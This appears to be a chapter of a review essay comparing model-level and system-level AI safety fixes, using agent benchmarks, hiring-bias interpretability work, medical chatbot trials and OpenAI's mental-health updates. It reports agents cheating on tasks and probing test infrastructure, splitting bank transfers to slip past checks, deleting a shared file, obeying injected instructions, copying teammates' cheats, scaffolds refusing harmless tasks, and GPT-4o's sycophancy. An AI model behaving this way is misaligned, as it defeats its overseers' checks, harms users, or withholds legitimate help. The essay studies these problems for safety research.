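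Yu and colleagues also tried blocking forbidden transfers in the bank's software. For Llama's arithmetic scenarios, they report that 82% of runs included an attempted violation and 41% a completed one, and they warn that such guardrails can hide persistent misbehaviour. The completed rate is exactly half the attempted rate, which may simply mean that Llama attempted violations equally often in both versions of the software and one version blocked them. In that case, the block worked without any improvement in the model. A check on the size of each transfer would still miss one tactic seen in the tests, splitting $2,000 into two transfers of $1,000.

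Both papers tested open models that are much less capable than the best commercial agents of late 2026, so their percentages may not apply to those agents. The results still show that testing a model in chat is a poor substitute for testing what it does with its tools.

### Giving different models the same tasks

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 20 models on the same 25 scenarios. It measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task without properly doing the task, or does the task in a way that crosses an obvious boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was using.

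*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The estimates for individual models are imprecise (the range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but not by enough to explain a gap of 62 percentage points, so the choice of model clearly matters for this behaviour.

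The comparison can't show which training step made the difference, because Astra and Flash come from different companies and differ in their pretraining text, size, rewarded tasks, and safety training. Comparing models from one company helps only a little. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, but a new release changes many things at once. To credit a particular training step, Anthropic would have to test the same model just before and just after it.

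A model's rank also depends on the hazard. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document an agent reads. The size of the gap between models depends on which ones are tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a test of five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. Their cheating rates ranged only from 7.8% to 14.1%.

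Instructions can also change cheating a lot. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Models cheated on 33.0% of attempts with no warning and on 8.5% when the prompt included a list of forbidden methods and a threat of automatic failure. Some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure, a small case of substitution. Cheating rose in four models, but each model tried each task only once per prompt, so those increases could be due to chance.

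Some apparent cheating may be a misunderstanding of the instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess program in all 20 games. After Hoang added a definition of ability as the model's own reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five games, and lost. Five games is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

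### A fix inside the model against a fix around it

Companies that screen job applicants with AI can tell the model to ignore race and gender, or alter how the model represents those traits. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared the two approaches. They gave models résumés that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender and asked whether to offer an interview. In a simple version of the test, four anti-bias instructions nearly eliminated the difference in interview rates.

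The researchers then added a real employer's name, location and description of its culture. With the same instructions, the racial gap for the model Mistral Small rose from about 2% to 11%, and gaps across the study reached 12%, consistently in favour of Black and female applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9% when they had to answer yes or no. Asking models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. An employer who tested an instruction in one prompt could therefore learn little about how it would work in another.

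The internal fix edits the model's activations as it reads a résumé. Karvonen and Marks recorded average activations for text about Black and white people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, u. They did the same for gender. If v is an activation and b is the midpoint between the two groups along u, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u measures how far the activation lies along the direction u. The edit moves every applicant's activation to the midpoint along u and leaves its components at right angles to u unchanged. It kept the gap below 2.5% in every test, usually below 1%, even when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

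This is good evidence that a model-level fix can be more robust than a prompt. In the RoBERTa experiment, by contrast, removing gender information before fine-tuning barely affected the finished classifier. One likely reason for the difference is that Karvonen and Marks made their edit in the running application, where no later training could undo it. They tested it on only four open models, and a company that rents a closed model over the internet can't edit the model's activations itself, so it would have to rely on the developer to do so.

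For agents, a Microsoft Research comparison in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the ideal grid. Under the paper's scheme, MOSAIC, an agent plans a step, writes a safety check if it sees a need for one, and then either acts or calls a special tool to refuse. The researchers added this scaffold to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without any training. In the table, a direct attack puts a malicious instruction in the prompt, and an indirect attack puts it in a tool's output.

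| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with scaffold | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on harmful tasks | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Successful direct attacks | 76% | 21% | 42% | 26% |
| Successful indirect attacks | 67% | 27% | 3% | 2% |
| Refusals of harmless tasks | 0% | 19% | 0% | 24% |

On harmful tasks, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 lowered the harm score by 0.20, and adding the scaffold to GPT-4o lowered it by 0.24. Doing both lowered it by 0.25, so the benefits overlap almost completely. A company already using GPT-5 would see the scaffold lower the score by only 0.05. The newer model helped much more than the scaffold against indirect attacks, but the scaffold helped more against direct attacks, so neither kind of fix was better in general.

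The scaffold also led the agents to refuse about one in five harmless versions of the same tasks. Part of the improvement may come simply from giving them a way to refuse, which the plain agents lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained four open models to follow the scheme. Training halved Qwen2.5-7B's harm score, from 0.18 to 0.09. After training, Phi-4's refusal rate on harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19%, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09 and both kinds of attack succeeded more often. Six more training runs of Qwen with identical settings gave harm scores from 0.03 to 0.15, so small differences between single runs are weak evidence.

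### One scaffold on three models

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, distinguish four levels of evidence:

- **Model level:** properties that training produces.
- **Response level:** the quality of answers to fixed inputs.
- **Interaction level:** how the model behaves over a conversation, such as whether it asks about an unclear request.
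- **Deployment level:** how the whole system behaves in an organisation, with its rules and oversight.

They argue that evidence at one level does not justify claims about a higher one. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, and the other has the model ask about allergies and current medication first. Any test of the model alone gives both hospitals the same score, although the second system is probably safer. This is a sound argument against inferring an application's safety from its model's score, but improving the model could still help both hospitals.

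Two trained coders then examined what 16 well-known benchmarks measure. None of the benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by stating the model's assumptions or how confident it is. Only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works. The pharmacy's model could therefore score well on all 16 and still give customers no way to notice a wrong dosage.

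Vishwarupe and colleagues tested whether a scaffold could supply the missing help by running three models with four scaffolds in 180 conversations, 15 for each combination. Coders, who did not know which scaffold was in use, scored support for checking from 0 to 2. A prompt that asked for such support raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every scaffold, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot.

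The same scaffold solved the problem for one model and did nothing for another, which is about as large as an interaction between model and system can be. With these four scaffolds, a company using GPT-4o could have closed the gap only by changing the model. The result is therefore better evidence that some fixes need both a suitable model and a suitable system than it is for Vishwarupe and colleagues' conclusion that the gap cannot be closed at the model level. The study examined only what the models wrote and did not measure whether users checked the answers or avoided a mistake.

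### Whether training can make actions safe

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that developers cannot put action safety into a model's weights. Training can teach a model not to write instructions for a weapon, because the harm is in the text. But when an agent deletes an account, the same command may be right or wrong depending on whether the user had the authority to order it, and the action goes too far if it uses any authority beyond what the user has authorised. The model has no access to this information, so on this view training can teach it only to react to suspicious words.

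They predict that safety training can leave a model less safe than before, and that no training on inputs and outputs can teach action safety. They support the first prediction with a model trained to resist injected instructions, which deleted a user's account in 78% of attacks that presented the deletion as a quality test. The model without this training refused. They support the second with ordinary tasks, involving no attacker, in which leading models often chose more powerful tools than the task required. Powerful tools tend to be easier to call, because a tool that searches a whole account needs fewer details than one that searches a single folder.

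Gupta and colleagues' results partly support these predictions, since refusals learned in chat often failed to prevent unsafe calls. An experiment on the models' internal activations helps explain why. In four of the five models, a signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring the signal to its chat level reversed only 13 to 34% of unsafe calls in four models. It reversed 90% in Gemma, almost always by stopping the model from calling a tool at all. Phi-4's decline after MOSAIC training is also consistent with the first prediction, although that training also made the model more useful.

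The other results do not fit the stronger claim that a model's weights cannot make its actions any safer. If that were true, models given the same tasks and information should do about equally badly, but cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. MOSAIC training also helped Qwen2.5-7B with attacks and tools that were absent from its training. Developers can also often tell the model what it may do. Adding one definition made a large difference in the chess test, and safety reminders reduced unsafe calls in all five models that Gupta and colleagues tested.

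A narrower version of the argument holds. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot to cancel "my mother's" prescription, and nothing in the conversation shows whether the mother agreed. The model receives the same words whether or not she did, so it can't act correctly in both cases. Training could teach it to ask for proof or decline every time, which is the best it can do, but only the pharmacy's records can show who has permission. Li and Zhao recommend that software outside the model compare each action with the user's permissions and allow it, narrow it or send it to a person. They also accept that it is hard to write down what a user has authorised for open-ended tasks.

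### Layered safeguards

If neither the model nor the system is reliable alone, it makes sense to use several safeguards. Suppose the model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a filter also catches 90%. If their failures are independent, the filter catches 90% of what the model misses, and 1% of dangerous requests get through. If both miss exactly the same requests, 10% get through and the filter adds nothing.

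Most pairs of safeguards fall somewhere between. When each layer misses a share q, and r is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

q² + r·q(1 − q).

| Correlation between failures | Gets past both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the number of failures, so the pharmacy can't predict that number just from how each layer performs alone. It would have to test both layers on the same requests and count the failures that both miss.

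There are signs that errors are highly correlated when the same model does a task and checks it. After GPT-4o received the MOSAIC scaffold, its harm score on the few harmful tasks it did not refuse was 0.67, about twice its average for all harmful tasks before the scaffold was added. Agarwal and colleagues think these are probably tasks that GPT-4o fails to recognise as harmful and then completes. A second check by GPT-4o would probably miss them too. Asking a model about its own conduct has a similar weakness. The British government's AI testing institute, AISI, found that models that had tried to cheat described the attempt as wrong less than half the time.

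Reading a model's reasoning can also fail to reveal bias. In the hiring study, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning behind biased decisions, by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender. A reviewer who relied on that reasoning would have approved those decisions.

Agents that work together can come to fail in the same ways. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat but the other agents could still see it, 34% cheated.

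Adding a second layer can also block more legitimate requests. If each of two layers blocks 10% of legitimate requests, together they block 19% when their errors are independent and 10% when they coincide. So the independence that improves protection also makes the chatbot less useful. The pharmacy could limit these false alarms by making its second layer a narrow rule, such as requiring a code sent to a person's phone before anyone else can cancel their prescription. Such a rule affects few customers and doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so a phrase that gets past the chatbot won't get past the rule, though the rule will still fail if the phone number on file is wrong.

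## Studies of people using well-behaved models

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the requests and a program or a trained coder scored the results, so no customers took part. On the pharmacy's website, a customer decides what to tell the chatbot and what to do about its answer. Either decision can go wrong even when the model writes nothing that a safety test would flag.

### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

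*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, until every group had produced 600 responses. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice.

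The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot groups' odds of naming a relevant condition. If the chatbot groups named one about a third of the time, the control group did so about 47% of the time. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group on the level of care, and people in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their problem was.

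Choosing the right level of care probably matters more to a patient than identifying the illness. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on seeking care, 41% of people who use AI for health information say a major reason is to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. The trial is better evidence that people missed out on a benefit in making that decision than that chatbots harmed them. The participants were also acting out a scenario, without the pain or fear that might make a sick person more or less careful.

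### Where the conversations broke down

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | A relevant condition came up in conversation | Chose the right level of care when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations. The gap between the models alone and the people using them was roughly 60 percentage points. About 26 of those points were lost because no relevant condition came up in the conversation, and at least 34 were lost because one did come up but people left it out of their answers.

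The first loss was partly due to missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

The later loss seems to come from how people chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from those suggestions at random.

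Some of the errors came from the models. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Any safety test should count the second answer as a failure, and better training could reduce such errors. But more medical knowledge alone would not have helped much. Users' accuracy at naming conditions was about 36% of the models' own, and if that ratio stayed the same, even a perfect model would have raised users' accuracy by less than two percentage points.

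Tests without human participants did not predict these results. The models usually passed matching questions from medical licensing exams, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on these questions while people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

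### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. To find out whether the gap has narrowed, researchers would have to test a newer model both alone and with users.

A trial in mainland China, with a target of 6,360 participants, has a suitable design (registration republished by Syfrah, 2025). Each participant read one of 48 short cases, guessed the diagnosis and the level of care needed, then guessed again using either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also tested DeepSeek alone on the same cases. The trial finished in July 2025, but the registration, last updated that November, contains no results.

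*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* compared 22 models on 45 cases, without users. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 cases, each in 16 variations. The product recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of too little insulin, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. When relatives or friends in borderline cases played down the symptoms, its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

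Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that this test was too much like an exam. It forced the model to choose among four lettered options and suppressed clarifying questions, which a real customer's chatbot can ask. The objection is reasonable, but being able to ask questions only helps if the chatbot actually asks them.

### What patients don't think to mention

In a typical medical test of a language model, someone has already picked out the symptoms that matter. A real patient may leave out the most important one because it seems unrelated. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha et al., 2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague complaint and a problem that a clinician could work with. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history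 alone matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

The researchers wrote four cases in which the symptoms seem minor at first. In one, a patient reports throwing up and suggests food poisoning. Over the next few messages, the patient mentions thirst, a "sugar problem", a skipped injection and odd breathing, which are signs of possible ketoacidosis, and then says they plan to go to sleep. In another, a patient blames a sore calf on a pulled muscle, but the calf turns out to be swollen after a long journey, which suggests a blood clot.

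In July 2026 the researchers sent these messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with and without a short system prompt. The prompt told the model to ask about urgency before giving advice, correct risky plans, recommend a level of care and write a summary for a clinician.

| Behaviour | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
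| Asked at least three questions about urgency in the first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asked about chronic illness or medication in the first reply to the vomiting patient | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Corrected a risky plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The prompt clearly changed the order of the conversation, but the third row of the table is the most worrying. In these runs the patient revealed the diabetes on schedule, whatever the model asked. The researchers therefore reran the vomiting and calf cases with a simulated patient who gave medical details only in answer to questions. In the vomiting case, diabetes came up before a scripted message revealed the skipped insulin in one of three runs without the prompt and none of three with it. In the calf case, the long car journey came up in all six runs. Every model recognised the danger once the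 decisive facts had been revealed.

The models' responses also depended on how alarming the opening message sounded. When the patient's first message mentioned chest pain, all three models started with emergency warnings and questions, even without the prompt.

This is a small demonstration in which each model was tested on each case once per condition. The team that wrote the cases also judged the conversations. There were no harmless cases, so the test would not have penalized a model for questioning people with minor illnesses excessively. The simulated patient is another weakness, because simulated patients represented real ones poorly in the UK trial.

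### What training could fix

Developers could probably teach chatbots to ask questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), US participants asked two chatbots their own health questions. The ordinary chatbot's first reply contained no question in 90.1% of cases, compared with 4.2% for a chatbot designed to seek context. *CARE-Bench* counts a request for missing information as the correct response to a message such as "I feel dizzy", and developers could reward the same behaviour in training.

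Current training may hinder models from noticing missing information. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that pretraining teaches a model to extend the text in front of it, not to notice what is absent. Extra medical training doesn't seem to be enough to fix this. *PSEBench* (2026) tested 15 models on assessing safety events in hospitals, and the three medical models ranked at the bottom. Missing information was a particular weakness. Hospital staff report these events, so the result may not apply to patients seeking advice.

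Teaching a model to ask the right question is harder than teaching it to ask questions in general. But the pharmacy's model may not need to ask about diabetes. The pharmacy probably filled the customer's insulin prescription, and a scaffold that gave the model this record would help a customer who didn't think to mention it. The model would still have to ask about anything outside the record, such as a skipped dose.

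Training the model to give one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities could also help people who would otherwise have to choose among its suggestions. That would make its advice easier to follow, whether the advice is right or wrong.

There is good evidence that the product matters even when the model stays the same. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 802 US adults in the Google Health app to either an agent that followed a structured procedure for preparing for a doctor's visit or a chatbot with minimal instructions, both running on the same model. Participants rated the agent's conversations higher, as did clinicians who didn't know which system had produced them, and safety ratings were high in every group. The clinicians' and participants' ratings were not significantly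 correlated, so a company couldn't rely on customer satisfaction to judge whether a conversation was medically sound. The researchers work for Google, and they measured how well people were prepared, not whether their health improved.

Other protection depends on staff. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every chat. No chat met the criteria the researchers had set for stopping it, though the physicians stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how the chatbot would have done alone, and the physicians were part of what made it safe. Nobody watches the chats on the pharmacy's website, and a customer with a summary to give a clinician would find the phone line closed at the weekend.

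### The same answer for different people

Advice that is safe for most users can be dangerous for a few. *Safe for Whom?* collected answers to health and personal finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals from each field invented users with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little social support. OpenAI's o3 then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular invented user.

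The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. Health advice scored about 4 for clients of medium vulnerability and 5 or 6 for those of low vulnerability. A developer who tested only for a generic user would therefore overestimate how safe the answers are for the people most likely to get hurt.

The researchers then added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. The paper describes the effect as minimal, but disclosure closed nearly half of the two-point gap. To benefit, however, the pharmacy's customers would have to volunteer several facts about themselves when asking only about a tablet.

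It made no significant difference whether the researchers added the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to share. For health questions, the two top-five lists had an average of 4.5 facts in common. This is compatible with the preformulation gap, because users apparently knew what mattered when they were given 14 factors to rank, while the vomiting patient had no such list to work from.

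A model scored the answers and no experts checked its scores, so the direction of these results is more credible than their size. The model may have marked down any general advice when given information that the client was vulnerable. Scoring answers from a professional who knew the client would show how much better an answer could be.

### Chatbot use and loneliness

Some harms could build up over weeks of conversations in which every answer is acceptable. Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI studied this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). For four weeks, 981 people used a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

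Random assignment makes the comparisons between these groups fairly trustworthy. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, though this advantage shrank among heavy users.

The more widely repeated finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use it. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use a chatbot more. The shrinking advantage of voice has a similar weakness, since it also depends on how much people chose to talk. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one made people lonelier than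 having none.

Refusal training would do little here, because a friendly chat about someone's day contains nothing to refuse. A developer could train a model to encourage people to see their friends, but the trial didn't test this, because it varied the voice and the topic and kept the underlying model the same.

### What these trials can show about a model-level fix

None of these trials randomly assigned people to the same model with and without a safety fix. The Google and MIT trials varied the product, so they show what a company can change without altering the model. The UK trial compared GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which differ in far more than their safety training.

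Even so, the UK results suggest that improving a model does not always improve its users' decisions. Tested alone, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, yet neither group of users differed detectably from the control group. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions when tested alone, but a relevant condition came up most often in its conversations with users. The trial could have missed small effects, because 600 responses per group are enough to reliably detect a difference of about eight percentage points in the share of people who choose correctly, but not one of two or three.

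A trial of a safety fix would probably have to detect an even smaller effect. If a fix reduced the share of users who make a dangerous decision from 5% to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Trials nearly that large are possible. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment with 179 physicians. For 117 of them, the researchers randomly chose which patients got access to a chatbot, and the two groups of patients each completed about 5,800 visits. Patients of the other 62 physicians had no access, so the researchers can check whether physicians treat patients without access differently once some of their other patients have consulted a chatbot. Some of the outcomes, including what patients did after the consultation, come from medical records.

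Researchers could use the same design to compare a model before and after a fix. Giving sick people a version known to be less safe would be hard to justify, but a developer could run the trial before it knew whether the new version was better, or use invented scenarios as in the UK. If the researchers also randomly assigned people to a plain chatbot or one that follows a structured procedure, they could test whether the fix still helps when the product asks better questions.

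## Measurements from deployed products after a model is changed

A company that retrains a popular chatbot changes it for millions of people at once. It can then examine real conversations on a scale that no trial with recruited users can match. OpenAI has published figures from such conversations on how ChatGPT replies to people in distress.

### OpenAI's October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better in conversations that suggest psychosis or mania, concern suicide or self-harm, or involve a user who seems to prefer the chatbot to other people. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the method. With help from more than 170 clinicians, the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, trained the model to follow them, and estimated how often the model's replies still fell short.

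| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in non-compliant replies, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Non-compliant replies in automated tests, before and after | 73%, 8% | 23%, 9% | 50%, 3% |
| Weekly users whose conversations show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

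The live-traffic figures compare the new model with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, on about 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They agreed with one another about whether a reply was acceptable 71 to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

In the automated tests, failures fell by 89%, 61% and 94%, so in two of the three areas the update looked better in the tests than in live traffic. The choice of test conversations may partly explain this. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Some of those failures may have been due to chance, so a model would usually do better on the same cases the next time, even if it had not improved.

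For live traffic, OpenAI published the percentage fall in bad replies but not the rates before and after. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would spare ten times as many people a bad reply.

These conversations are a tiny share of the total, but ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If 0.15% of those users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

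Rare cases are also hard to count. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows real signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 90% of these but flags 0.1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. An improvement among flagged messages would therefore mostly concern people who were not in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection produces some false positives and warns that its estimates may change materially.

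After the update, the share of wrong answers on a test of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. Some of that increase could be chance, but a real decline in accuracy would affect many more users than the improvement did.

Less than six weeks after the October update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported slightly worse results for GPT-5.1 Instant in automated tests on mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI's mental-health scores correspond to failure rates of 75% for the August model, 6% for the October model and 12% for GPT-5.1 Instant. The new model therefore kept most of the improvement but failed about twice as often as the October model. In early measurements on live users, it seemed to do slightly better than the October model on mental health, but the margins of error were wide because there were so few relevant conversations.

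### Better replies and fewer injuries

OpenAI measured what the model wrote, not whether fewer people became ill or hurt themselves. The UK trial suggested that better advice from a model does not always improve its users' decisions.

The fall in bad replies could also overstate or understate the fall in harm, because some bad replies are much worse than others. OpenAI counted every reply that did not fully comply with its guides. Suppose that of 100 such replies, 90 leave out a helpline number and ten encourage a delusion. Training that corrected 65 of the 90 would cut bad replies by 65% but leave all ten dangerous ones. Training that corrected only the ten dangerous ones would cut bad replies by just 10% but might prevent most of the harm.

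Even replies that comply may not help much with emotional reliance. OpenAI published a model reply to a user who says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The reply recommends human company, then asks what makes the chatbot easier to talk to. The question is reasonable, but it also invites the user to keep chatting, and nobody has shown that such replies lead people to see their friends more often.

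### Several changes at once

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from training, because OpenAI was changing other parts of the product at the same time. On 4 August, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions (*What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). On 2 September, it announced that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which spend longer on a reply (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). By 28 September, it was testing a system that could switch models from one message to the next, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT reproduced in Willison (2025). OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines.

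Routing is the biggest problem in interpreting the figures because it changes which model replies. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that the system could send sensitive parts of a conversation to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected a non-reasoning model. That user would get a safer reply even though nobody had retrained the model they chose. Training and routing also depend on each other, since routing helps only if the model that receives the conversation is better.

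Hotline links could prevent injuries, but they would affect the measured rate only if OpenAI counted them as part of the reply. Break reminders began before the August baseline, so they can explain little of the drop in the measured rate unless OpenAI later changed them or they took time to work. They would be a more serious problem for a study that tracked injuries from earlier in the summer.

OpenAI attributes the fall in the psychosis category to the model update, but the fall in the self-harm category to "additional safeguards and the improved model". The automated tests are better evidence that training made some difference, because they compare one model with another. OpenAI would have had to vary the model and the safeguards separately to measure how much each contributed in live traffic.

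OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports automated tests on disallowed content, run without system-level safeguards. The model's score on sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806, a statistically significant decline. ChatGPT users may have been no worse off, because OpenAI applies another safeguard there to stop graphic erotic content from reaching them. A company that used the same model without an equivalent filter would get the full decline.

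### Summaries carried between conversations

A model that has access to only one conversation cannot detect some dangers. If a user mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller in a new conversation on Thursday, the second question looks ordinary on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system-level remedy called safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

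OpenAI reports that, in tests across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm. The tests were internal and used difficult scenarios, so they do not show how much responses improved in live traffic.

The 39% is not comparable with October's 65%, because it measures an increase in good replies and the 65% measures a decrease in bad ones. Converting one to the other requires the starting rate of safe replies, which OpenAI does not give. If 60% of replies were safe before the change, a relative improvement of 39% would raise that to 83% and cut unsafe replies by 58%. If only 40% were safe, it would cut unsafe replies by 26%.

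Training also contributed to these gains, because OpenAI taught the model to use the notes and to recognise warning signs within a conversation. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, and notes about other conversations probably contributed little to those improvements.

The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note could make the model treat an ordinary question as a threat. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. OpenAI describes the summaries as part of ChatGPT, so the pharmacy would probably have to build its own version and decide how long to keep notes on its customers' suicidal thoughts.

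### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

One change to a model can also spread harm widely. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

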